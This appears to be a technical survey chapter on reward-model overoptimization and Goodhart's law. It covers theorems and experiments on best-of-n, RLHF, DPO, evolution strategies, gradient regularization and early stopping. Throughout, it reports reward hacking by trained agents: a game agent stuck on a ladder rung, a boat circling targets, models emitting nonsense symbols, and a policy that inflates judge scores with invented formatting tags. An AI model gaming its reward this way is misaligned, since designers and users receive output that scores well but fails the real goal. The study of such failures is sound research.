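One way to judge a proxy is by its regret, the true utility that designers lose by optimizing the proxy instead of true utility. *STARC* (2023) introduces a family of distances between reward functions that bound the worst-case regret from above and below, so a small distance guarantees a small loss and a large distance means a large loss is possible. The distance is zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies the same way.

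Strong optimization is therefore nearly safe when the proxy is close enough to true utility by this measure. But designers can't calculate that distance without knowing true utility. In practice they usually measure a reward model's average error on a sample of outputs, and that error can be low even when regret is high.

Suppose true utility runs from 0 to 1 and the best ordinary answer is worth 0.9. The reward model scores every answer correctly except for one worthless kind, to which it gives 1. If the reference policy writes such an answer once in a million times, the reward model's average error on that policy's outputs is one in a million. Fully optimizing the reward model's score nevertheless makes the system write only worthless answers, a loss of 0.9 compared with the best ordinary answer. Testing the reward model on another 100,000 outputs from the reference policy would probably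 miss the fault, since there is about a 90% chance that none would be of this kind.

If the proxy is never off by more than $e$ in any state, optimizing it completely loses at most $2e$ per step, because its estimate can be at most $e$ too high for the selected policy and at most $e$ too low for the best policy. But even when $e$ is a small fraction of the largest rewards, it can be large compared with what any policy can earn.

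Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, construct a three-state environment in which this happens. The common state gives no reward, and an agent that tries to leave it succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step. If it succeeds, it reaches an instrumental goal, a stage on the way to what the designers want, where it receives a reward of $-1$ per step. The agent can stay there or move on to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward $M$ and then returns it to the common state.

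Let $M$ be 1,000 and $\epsilon$ be 1/100. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal, so it earns 999 every 102 steps. Now suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the instrumental goal a reward of $M/20$, or 50, instead of −1.

| Policy | True utility per step | Proxy score per step |
|---|---|---|
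| Always move on | 9.8 | 10.3 |
| Remain in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Remain at the instrumental goal | −1 | 50 |

Completely optimizing this proxy produces the worst policy available, and a proxy reward of 50 at the instrumental goal is more than enough to cause this. In general, the agent stays at the instrumental goal if the proxy's reward there exceeds $\epsilon M/(1+\epsilon)$, which is 9.9 here. At that threshold the proxy's error is 10.9, only about 1% of the reward at the terminal goal. An error this small can do so much damage because the agent can collect the mistaken reward at every step but can visit the terminal goal only rarely. Even the best policy therefore earns only 9.8 per step, which is less than the error.

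The error may arise because people judging a state count the future rewards it leads to as well as the reward it gives now. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, Alice dislikes vegetables but chooses them over ice cream because she wants to be healthy. Her assistant may wrongly conclude that she likes vegetables.

Marklund and colleagues model this mistake as a proxy that mixes each state's true reward with its value, meaning the future reward expected from it relative to the average. Suppose the proxy in the example above is 90% reward and 10% value. With the common state set to zero, the instrumental goal scores about 97 and the terminal goal about 999, so the agent again stays at the instrumental goal. They prove that for any fixed share of value, however small, there are environments of this form in which complete optimization leads to the worst policy. For a share of 1%, $\epsilon$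 below 1/300 and $M$ above 90,000 are enough.

More data doesn't necessarily correct the mistake. Learning a reward from comparisons usually assumes that people prefer whichever piece of behaviour contains more reward. Marklund and colleagues suppose instead that people also consider where the behaviour leads. If people compare single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward for each state equals its value plus a constant, even with unlimited data. In the example, optimizing this reward leads to the worst policy whenever $M$ is above about 1.01. Comparing longer pieces of behaviour produces a mixture of reward and value.

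Marklund and colleagues describe a similar failure in a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and others, in which an agent learned the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from a reward model. The agent had to use a ladder to reach a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there because the reward model gave it credit for being close to the key. In a boat-racing game with a hand-written reward, an agent drove in circles and kept hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race.

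In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to reward progress without changing the ranking of policies. Roughly, the agent gains a bonus when it reaches a promising state and loses it when it leaves, so it earns nothing extra by waiting or going in circles. This method corrects the proxy without changing the optimizer.

Marklund and colleagues prove their theorem only for the three-state example. They expect similar problems in environments where the agent can rarely return to high-reward states but can spend a long time in states that lead to them. They also acknowledge that real reward models are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value.

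### How much information a safe proxy must carry

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, the 2026 paper that contains Goldilocks' law, Marklund and colleagues measure a proxy's accuracy in bits of information about true utility. They ask how many bits a proxy must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximize it. Designers must fix the proxy before the agent learns exactly how its environment works and finds the policy with the highest expected proxy score. Each policy leads to an outcome, possibly at random. The proxy and true utility depend only on that outcome, and true utility lies between −1 and 1.

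The contemporary value is the highest average true utility that a policy can achieve when it is chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designers' wishes. It represents the world before anyone deploys a capable AI system. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless.

The primordial value is the best average true utility that results when a capable agent maximizes a reward function with no information about the environment or the designers' wishes. Marklund and colleagues expect this value to be much lower, because a superintelligent robot that maximized the output of an untrained network would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. They set a safety threshold between the two values and call any average result below it catastrophic.

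The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which any policy can bring it about. The theorem averages this probability over the environments the agent might face.

Let $p$ be the highest average attainability of any outcome, $v$ the safety threshold, and $b$ the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the average result is at least $v$, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about true utility:

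$$\frac{1}{p}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{b}+(1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-b}\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability $v$ and one that does so with probability $b$. With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, it is about 2.33 bits. Attainability then makes an enormous difference:

| Highest attainability | Minimum information | Storage needed |
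|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 bits | Less than a byte |
| One in a million | 2.3 million bits | About 290 kilobytes |
| One in a trillion | 2.3 trillion bits | About 290 gigabytes |

The middle figure, 2.3 million bits, is modest. One human choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so designers who relied only on these comparisons would need at least 2.3 million of them. But a pretrained model may already contain a good deal of information about what people want. The last figure is much harder to reach. A reward model with 3 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, holds only 48 billion bits.

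A simple version of their proof shows why rare attainability is such a problem. Suppose that 1% of outcomes are safe and the rest are unsafe. Give each outcome a random label from 1 to 1,000,000. The environment selects one label at random, and the agent can reach only the outcomes with that label. Each outcome therefore has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable.

The agent picks the reachable outcome with the highest proxy score. The designers don't know which label the environment will select, so their proxy has to work for all of them. In effect, the proxy determines a million top-scoring outcomes, one for each label. For the agent to end up safe half the time, half of those outcomes must be safe on average. With a proxy that contained no information, 1% would be safe on average.

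Raising the chance that one favourite is safe from 1% to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits of information about which outcomes are safe. Information the designers give about outcomes with one label doesn't help with another label, so they need 2.33 bits for each label, or 2.33 million in all. They can't reduce this total by making some favourites much safer than others, because each additional percentage point of safety takes more bits than the one before.

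Marklund and colleagues believe the requirement would be too demanding to meet in practice. In their example, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid, and an outcome is the whole future record of requests, data and logs. They suggest that describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that designers might need to describe millions or billions of such outcomes in case most prove unattainable.

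These sizes are guesses and don't come from the theorem. With a threshold of 0.5, the expression in brackets grows slowly as the baseline falls. It is only 5.6 bits at a baseline of 0.0001, and it would reach a terabyte only if the baseline were about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion.

### Whether values are really so hard to describe

The theorem assumes that the true utilities of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good or bad reveals nothing about any other. Human values don't fit this assumption. If a plan is bad because it causes a blackout, many other plans that cause blackouts are probably bad too, and one short rule can cover them.

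Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same true utility, and utilities are independent across groups. The formula stays the same, except that $p$ is now the highest average attainability of any group. This can greatly reduce the requirement, because an agent that can't produce one exact sequence of events may still be able to produce some sequence of that general kind. If the agent can reach some group half the time, the minimum in our example drops to 4.7 bits.

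They argue that groups probably won't help this much. If the environment is deterministic and the outcomes in a group are always either all attainable or all unattainable, a group is no easier to reach than a single outcome. But this assumption is extreme. If a group instead contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, there is a 63% chance that the agent can reach at least one of them, and the minimum is only 3.7 bits. The size of the requirement therefore depends heavily on whether similar outcomes become unattainable together, which Marklund and colleagues have not measured.

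Both versions also assume that what the designers want is unrelated to what the agent can attain. But people know a lot about what is possible, and much of what they value is already part of ordinary life. The formula also uses the most attainable outcome or group, so one reliable option is enough to make the minimum small. If designers know that a system can always switch itself off and that this would be acceptable, they can write a very short proxy that rewards only switching off, which would make the system safe but useless.

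The formula gives the minimum information a proxy needs, so a proxy with more than that can still be unsafe. It concerns the average result across possible environments and true utilities, so a proxy below the minimum can turn out well in a particular case. The formula applies only to an agent that fully maximizes its proxy, so it is compatible with Goldilocks' law.

Designers must convey much of this information only because they have to specify the proxy in advance. In the version with a million labels, designers who could wait until the environment had selected a label would need to convey only about 2.3 bits, because they could ignore the other 999,999. Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest that an agent should keep learning what people want while it acts, asking them about outcomes it is unsure of.

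## Whether some search algorithms exploit a proxy less than others

Designers who can't improve their proxy can still choose the search algorithm. Two algorithms may reach the same proxy score through different behaviour, and one may do less harm than the other. Researchers test this by giving several algorithms the same proxy and comparing the results on a better measure of the intended goal.

### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

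In 2022, Gao and colleagues compared best-of-n sampling with reinforcement learning. Both methods started from the same 1.2-billion-parameter model and used the same proxy reward models. For reinforcement learning they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which changes the model in many steps and discourages large changes in any one step. Nearly all the PPO runs had no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

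Gold reward rose and then fell with both methods. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Two simple curves fit the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

$R$ is the gold reward relative to the starting model, so zero means no improvement. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on which of the two methods is used and on the reward model's size and training data. Roughly, $a$ is how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $b$ is how fast the reward model's errors reduce the gain.

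Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. The slope is $a - 2bd$ for best-of-n and $a - b - b\ln d$ for reinforcement learning. Setting each slope to zero and solving for the distance $d$ gives the first row of this table, and substituting each distance into its curve gives the second.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $a/(2b)$ | $e^{a/b-1}$ |
| Gold reward at the peak | $a^2/(4b)$ | $b\,e^{a/b-1}$ |
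| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | $a/b$ | $e^{a/b}$ |

Best-of-n loses all its gain at twice the distance where the gain peaks, or four times the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning loses all its gain at about 2.7 times its peak distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. It also needs more KL divergence to reach its peak, so its gain both rises and falls more slowly as KL divergence increases.

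But equal KL divergence doesn't mean equal optimization. Almost all of the divergence from best-of-n comes from selecting for a higher score, while reinforcement learning also changes the model in ways that don't affect the score. Suppose a model learns to begin every answer with a stock phrase that the starting model used once in 22,000 answers, and otherwise writes as it did before. Its KL divergence is ln 22,000, or about 10 nats, the same as for picking the best of 60,000 answers. If the reward model ignores the phrase, none of that divergence raises the score. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare different algorithms.

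The comparison changes again if we measure the effort each method takes. For best-of-n, suppose $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$. The gain then peaks at $n \approx 1{,}400$ and doesn't disappear until $n$ reaches about 200 billion. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If the fitted curve holds that far, a run that peaks after 1,000 steps will have lost its entire gain after about 2,700. It is much harder to push best-of-n far enough to lose its gain, but only because sampling so many answers takes so much computation.

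Gao and colleagues also compared the two methods at equal proxy scores and found them much more similar. Reinforcement learning initially had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward, but it later reached a higher peak in gold reward. Which method looks safer therefore depends largely on the measure used to compare them, and gold reward eventually falls with both.

The fitted curves predict averages well. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Results for single questions are less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge". With 100 to 1,000 answers, the top answer was about a tornado, and it had almost four times the sponge answer's proxy score but a far lower gold score. With 30,000 answers, the top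 answer described a pothole, and its gold score was slightly higher than the sponge answer's.

Gao and colleagues found little sign that a more capable model exploits the same reward model more. When they optimized a 6-billion-parameter model instead of the 1.2-billion-parameter one, gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. They tried only these two sizes, though, and noted that neither model was powerful enough to manipulate its reward model deliberately. Improving the proxy by enlarging the reward model had a clearer effect, steadily lowering $b$ for both methods.

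### Training directly on preferences

If optimizing a learned reward model causes the trouble, designers might try to do without one. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the language model learns from people's choices between answers, and nobody trains a separate reward model. The method relies on a fact about RLHF with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$. The best policy for a reward $r$ makes each answer's probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. We can also read this backwards, so that every policy implies a reward:

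$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

Training then adjusts the policy so that the answers people preferred have higher implied rewards than the answers they rejected. Let $m$ be the preferred answer's implied reward minus the rejected one's. DPO minimizes $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, which keeps falling as $m$ grows, so widening the gap always reduces the loss. A variant called IPO minimizes $(m-1)^2$, which pulls the gap towards 1. Another, SLiC, minimizes $\max(0, 1-m)$, which stops falling once the gap reaches 1.

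*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested all three on summarizing Reddit posts. The researchers trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with seven values of $\beta$, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. Quality again rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. When $\beta$ was small enough to let the policy move far from the starting model, quality often peaked after only a quarter of the training data.

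The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fits these results when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold reward. But Rafailov and colleagues report that a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fits about equally well. The results therefore suggest that quality rises and then falls, but they don't show that these methods behave more like reinforcement learning than like best-of-n.

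IPO overoptimized less than the other two, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline. This is some evidence that the algorithm matters. But IPO also ended at a lower KL divergence for the same $\beta$, so part of its advantage may come from changing the model less.

Overoptimization can happen even without a reward model to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues explain this by the number of policies that fit the same data equally well. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the reference policy gives A and B equal probability. One person prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. The DPO loss is then at its minimum whenever the policy gives A and B equal probability. The policy could give each of them 50%, but it could also give each of them 1% and give 98% to C, which nobody has judged.

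The comparisons contain no information about C, with or without a reward model, so the details of training determine how often the model gives that answer. Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a single comparison between two sequences of actions. With all three methods, the network came to give substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data.

### Evolution strategies

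Reinforcement learning usually explores by having a model sample different answers. Evolution strategies explore by changing the model itself. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used this older technique to train language models with billions of parameters. Each round of training works as follows:

1. Make 30 copies of the model and add small random noise to every parameter of each copy.
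2. Have each copy answer the training prompts, always choosing its most likely next word, and score the answers.
3. Rescale the 30 scores so that their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1.
4. Move the original model towards the noise that raised the score and away from the noise that lowered it.

In symbols, with parameters $\theta$, noise $\epsilon_i$, rescaled scores $Z_i$, learning rate $\eta$ and $N = 30$ copies, the update is

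$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\epsilon_i$$

To compare side effects, Qiu and colleagues trained the language model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to give short answers. The reward was minus the difference in length between the model's answer and the shortest correct answer to the prompt. Because the reward depends only on length, an answer can score well without being correct or even consisting of words. If the prompt asks for a primary colour, any string of three symbols gets the same maximum reward as "Red".

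The study compared evolution strategies with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. With groups of 30 answers, GRPO had the same amount of training experience as evolution strategies. Each setting had four runs of 1,000 rounds with different random seeds.

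| Method | Setting | Reward | KL divergence | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | KL weight 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Sometimes |
| GRPO | KL weight 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Sometimes |
| GRPO | KL weight 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | None |
| GRPO | KL weight 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | None |
| Evolution strategies | Noise scale 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | None |
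| Evolution strategies | Noise scale 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | None |

The formula never gives a score above zero, so the rewards in the table must be on a rescaled version of it. The ± figures are standard deviations across runs. With a KL weight of 0 or 0.01, GRPO sometimes produced models that output short strings of nonsensical symbols. The averages in the first two rows leave out these models. Evolution strategies produced no such models, even though they had no KL penalty and reached similar rewards.

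The absence of nonsense at a similar reward is stronger evidence than the lower KL divergences. Qiu and colleagues reasonably use the lower divergences to show that a model has kept more of its original behaviour, but different algorithms can produce very different KL divergences for the same amount of optimization, as the comparison between best-of-n and reinforcement learning showed.

That result comes from one model and one very simple reward, with two training prompts and eight test prompts. There were also few runs. A method that hacked the reward in half its runs would still have about a 6% chance of showing no hacking in four runs.

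The reward is also an easy test because a correct answer of the right length already gets the highest possible score, so the model never has to give up correctness to score higher. As in the earlier rectangle example, the proxy gives the same score to a good and a bad outcome, so one algorithm can reach a better outcome than another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem concerns proxies whose highest scores require a sacrifice. The conciseness experiment doesn't test such a proxy, and it doesn't push the reward to its maximum.

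Evolution strategies probably didn't avoid hacking just because they were too weak to find the hack. In a separate arithmetic task where the reward did check correctness, they raised the same model's accuracy from 31.2% to 66.8%, compared with 55.1% for PPO and at most 54.2% for GRPO.

Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. GRPO samples at every word, so it has many chances to stumble on a symbol that earns a high reward and then reinforce it. Evolution strategies also reward the whole neighbourhood of a solution. As *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) explains, they try to maximize the average score of the noisy copies:

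$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[R(\theta + \sigma\epsilon)\right]$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise scale. A solution does well by this measure only if most small changes to the model leave its score high.

Suppose the reward depends on one parameter and has two bell-shaped peaks, far apart. The honest solution's peak has height 0.9 and width $10\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the noise scale, and the hack's peak has height 1 and width $0.1\sigma$. Averaging over the noise, as evolution strategies do, multiplies the height of a peak of width $w$ by $w/\sqrt{w^2+\sigma^2}$, so the averaged reward is 0.896 at the honest solution and about 0.1 at the hack. Evolution strategies therefore favour the honest solution, while a search for the single highest score favours the hack.

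But the averaging favours broad peaks, whether or not the solutions there are honest. If the honest solution has a narrow peak of height 1 and the hack has a broad peak of height 0.9, evolution strategies favour the hack, while a search for the single highest score would find the honest solution. Evolution strategies help only if hacks tend to have narrower peaks than good behaviour. Qiu and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that they don't yet have direct evidence for it.

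### Gradient regularization

Reinforcement learning can be made to favour broad peaks too. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do this by penalizing steepness. Let $J(\theta)$ be the average proxy reward of a model with parameters $\theta$. Its gradient, $\nabla J(\theta)$, lists how quickly that reward changes as each parameter changes. Instead of maximizing $J$ alone, they maximize

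$$J(\theta) - \gamma\,\lVert\nabla J(\theta)\rVert^2$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. At each update, they calculate the gradient, take a tiny trial step along it and calculate it again. The change between the two gradients shows which way the reward gets steeper, so the update can lean the other way. This more than doubled the time for an update, from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but writing the answers for each update took 7.4 seconds anyway.

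Their theoretical argument has three steps:

1. Penalizing steep gradients leads training towards flat maxima, where small changes to the parameters hardly lower the proxy reward.
2. At a flat maximum, the model is unlikely to produce two similar answers with very different proxy rewards.
3. If similar answers really are similar in quality, any pair with very different proxy rewards shows that the proxy is wrong, so a policy that produces fewer such pairs avoids this kind of error.

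We can put numbers on the third step. Reward models usually turn the difference between two answers' rewards into a probability that people will prefer the higher-scoring one. A difference of 0.5 means about 62%, and a difference of 3 means about 95%. Suppose the true rewards of similar answers never differ by more than 0.5. If a proxy scores two similar answers more than 3 apart, it gives a probability of at least 95% when the true probability is at most 62%. Ackermann and colleagues prove that if such pairs make up a tenth of the pairs the policy produces, the proxy's average prediction loss is at least 0.022 above the best possible.

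The inequality guarantees that a proxy is inaccurate if there are many sharp differences, but a proxy can also be inaccurate when there are few. The proof also assumes continuous actions with random noise around an average, whereas language models choose from a fixed set of words. It also needs a way to measure how similar two answers are, and a maths solution with one changed digit may be worthless even though it looks almost identical to the original.

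Ackermann and colleagues therefore rely on experiments to connect the theory to language models. They began with reference resets, an existing technique that keeps a KL penalty but regularly replaces the reference policy with the current one. After each reset, the gradient grew sharply, then shrank once the reward levelled off. As it shrank, the reward model became more accurate on the current policy's answers.

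On the Reddit summaries, reference resets raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, as judged by a gold model. Resets also improved two of the three other models tested, while the remaining model's win rate fell from 82.5% to 82.0%. In theory, the best policy after several resets is the same as the best policy under a single, weaker KL penalty, but no fixed penalty that Ackermann and colleagues tried matched the resets. Two procedures with the same theoretical optimum can therefore produce different models, because training doesn't reach the optimum and the resulting model depends on the path training takes.

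They then tested the explicit gradient penalty on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The proxy was a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that compared each solution with the correct answer and scored it from 1 to 5. For comparison, they trained models with a rule-based reward, which checked the final answer exactly and gave some credit for correct formatting. The table shows accuracy on new problems.

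| | 0.5B model, language-model judge | 1.5B model, language-model judge | 0.5B model, rule-based reward | 1.5B model, rule-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Without regularization, the smaller model learned to raise the judge's scores sharply by adding extra brackets and invented formatting tags, while its real accuracy peaked early. The larger model ended up far worse than it had started, which counts as reward hacking even under Laidlaw and colleagues' strict definition. Gradient regularization did much better than the KL penalty for both sizes. For the 0.5B model, the gap is large compared with the standard deviation across three runs, which was 2.8 points with gradient regularization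 and 1.7 with the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues don't report standard deviations for the 1.5B model.

Replacing the language-model judge with a more accurate proxy, the rule-based reward, helped more than gradient regularization did (last two columns). Unregularized training with the rule-based reward scored 52.1% for the smaller model and 72.9% for the larger one, compared with 41.0% and 67.8% for gradient regularization with the judge. Gradient regularization still made up for much of the judge's weakness.

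Gradient regularization also worked on general instructions, where no rule can check the answer. Ackermann and colleagues tuned the strength of each method separately and used GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge. A 3-billion-parameter model won 59.2% of comparisons with reference answers when trained with gradient regularization, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. In a repeat of the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and three different reward models, gradient regularization had the clearest advantage when the reward model was weak. With the most accurate reward model, reference resets did slightly better. This fits the idea that gradient regularization protects against errors in the proxy.

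### When the harmful solution is the flat one

Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method may favour flat but incorrect maxima. If so, it could even cause reward hacking, and a small gradient would be falsely reassuring. They saw no such case in their experiments and knew of no proxy with this problem.

If a reward model favours long answers, the error may not create a sharp peak, because making an answer slightly longer or shorter probably changes its score only slightly. Rafailov and colleagues found that language models, especially small ones, picked up strongly on length when trained directly on preferences. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent overoptimization.

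The two-attribute example, in which the proxy is $s_1$ and the designers want a high value of $s_1 + s_2$, is a clearer case. Suppose a system sets $s_2$ and spends the rest of its budget on $s_1$. At the best state, (0, 0), a small decrease in $s_2$ raises the proxy by about the same amount. At $s_2 = -5$, the proxy changes only about 0.003 times as fast as $s_2$, and at $s_2 = -10$, about 0.00002 times as fast. The proxy is flattest where the designers are worst off, so the gradient penalty and the proxy both push the system away from the best state.

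Gradient regularization also leaves the proxy's highest peak where it was. The gradient is zero at the top of a smooth peak, however narrow, so the penalty there is zero too. The penalty makes a narrow peak harder to climb but doesn't lower its top, so an optimizer that fully maximized the penalized reward would still end at the proxy's maximum, and the theorem on complete optimization would still apply. The theorem may not apply to evolution strategies with a fixed noise scale, because averaging can move the maximum. But they would then be maximizing a different quantity, and nothing guarantees that the designers would prefer it.

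An algorithm's bias can therefore affect which of several solutions with similar proxy scores the search finds, and this can help a great deal when bad solutions are fragile. The bias favours the solutions the designers would prefer only when that preference correlates with a property the algorithm already favours, such as flatness.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* puts a number on a related limit. In its model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed gold reward, and each answer suits a given prompt with probability $p$. A policy learns about these rewards only from $M$ comparisons between answers. If its average KL divergence from a reference policy that knows nothing about the rewards is at most $K$, its average gain in gold reward, in standard deviations, is at most

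$$\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The part of the formula that depends on $M$ comes from the limited number of answers in the data. The comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and on average at most $2pM$ of these suit a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those brings no gain on average. A policy can at best choose the best suitable answer in the data, and the formula limits how good that answer can be on average.

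For example, with 300,000 comparisons and $p$ equal to one in a thousand, no algorithm can gain more than about 3.6 standard deviations, however far it moves from the reference policy. Doubling the comparisons raises the limit to only about 3.8. The limit applies to every way of turning the comparisons into a policy, with or without a reward model. In language model experiments, the predicted form closely fit the results for best-of-n and another method that gradually shifts probability towards high-scoring answers.

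The model is a simplification, because real reward models can use what they learn about one answer to judge similar ones. It also sets only an upper limit on how much an algorithm can gain, and a bad algorithm can still do much worse. Within the model, designers who let the policy move freely can raise the limit only by collecting more comparisons or making each one relevant to more prompts, both of which improve the information behind the proxy.

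## Stopping before the proxy turns harmful

Early stopping ends optimization while a higher proxy score is still available, so the theorem on complete optimization doesn't apply. But stopping too late can still do harm, as in the two-attribute example, and designers have to choose the stopping point without seeing true utility.

### Policies as points and rewards as directions

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) derives a stopping rule from geometry. It describes a policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. In a finite environment, each policy is then a point in a polytope, a flat-faced shape whose corners are deterministic policies. As in the cleaning robot's cube, every reward function has one direction in which its score rises fastest.

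The angle between the proxy's direction and true utility's direction measures how much the two disagree. At 0°, they rank all policies the same way. If the angle is below 90°, a small step in the proxy's direction also raises true utility, unless a face blocks the step.

Suppose a robot decides each day whether to vacuum a hall and whether to polish its floor. The designers value vacuuming at 2 and polishing at −1, because people slip on polished floors. The proxy has the same value for vacuuming but +1 for polishing. A policy is a point in a square, and its coordinates are the share of days the robot vacuums and the share it polishes. The proxy increases fastest in the direction (2, 1) and true utility in the direction (2, −1), and the angle between them is about 53°.

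Karwowski and colleagues study steepest ascent, which always changes the policy in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. They expect most training algorithms to follow a roughly similar path. If the robot starts by doing each job half the time, the path has two straight stretches:

| Days vacuuming | Days polishing | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 75% | 2.75 | 1.25 |
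| 100% | 100% | 3 | 1 |

At first the robot does more of both jobs, and the extra vacuuming outweighs the extra polishing. Once it vacuums every day, it has reached a side of the square and can raise the proxy only by polishing more, which lowers true utility.

In a larger environment, the path can hit many faces. It has to turn at each one, and any turn may take it in a direction that lowers true utility. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy's gain per unit of distance shrinks along the path, so the path points further and further from the proxy's direction. Later stretches are therefore riskier, especially if the angle between the proxy and true utility is large.

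### The stopping rule

Suppose the designers don't know true utility but are confident that its direction lies within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy's. If the next stretch of the path makes an angle $\varphi$ with the proxy's direction, it could make an angle as large as $\varphi + \theta$ with true utility's direction. True utility might fall if $\varphi + \theta$ is more than 90°, or equivalently if $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$.

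The designers can check this by looking only at the proxy. Its gain per unit of distance is $\cos\varphi$ times $\lVert R \rVert$, the fastest rate at which it can rise in any direction. They should therefore stop as soon as

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy score}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin\theta\,\lVert R \rVert$$

For the robot, the fastest rate is √5, or about 2.24, and with $\theta$ at 53° the threshold is 1.79. The proxy rises at a rate of 2.24 on the first stretch and only 1 along the side of the square, so the rule stops the robot at the second row of the table, which is the best point on the path. The best policy overall, vacuuming every day and never polishing, has a true utility of 2, but the path doesn't pass through it.

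As long as $\theta$ is at least as large as the actual angle, the rule stops before true utility starts to fall. With steepest ascent, it also stops at the policy on the path with the best worst case across all reward functions of a given size within $\theta$ of the proxy. With an algorithm whose rate of gain doesn't steadily shrink, the rule may stop at a worse point, but it still stops before true utility starts to fall.

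Karwowski and colleagues also find the policy with the best worst case among all policies, not just those on the path. They maximize the proxy minus a penalty for moving at right angles to the proxy's direction, and the penalty grows with $\theta$. For the robot, this method picks the same policy as the stopping rule.

### How often stopping helped, and what it cost

The researchers tested the rule in small simulated environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff to avoid, branching trees, and random environments with up to 512 states. In each one, they generated two random reward functions. They used the first as true utility and blended the two to make ten proxies, some close to true utility and others far from it.

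They then optimized each proxy with increasing strength and looked for a drop, meaning true utility was lower under full optimization than at its peak. They varied the strength in two ways. One rewards the agent for acting randomly and gradually reduces that reward, and the other makes actions with higher expected proxy scores increasingly likely.

A drop appeared in 19.3% of the experiments, often enough to show that the effect isn't limited to one environment. The figure doesn't estimate how often the effect occurs in real systems, because the experiments made proxies by blending the true objective with random numbers, which designers don't do. It also counts drops of any size.

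The stopping rule prevented the drop every time, but it also reduced reward by an average of 10% to 44%, depending on the type and size of the environment. In about four-fifths of the experiments, there was no drop to prevent. The rule is cautious because it stops as soon as any reward function within $\theta$ would fall, even if nearly all the others would keep rising. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to true utility.

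### How rough the bound can be

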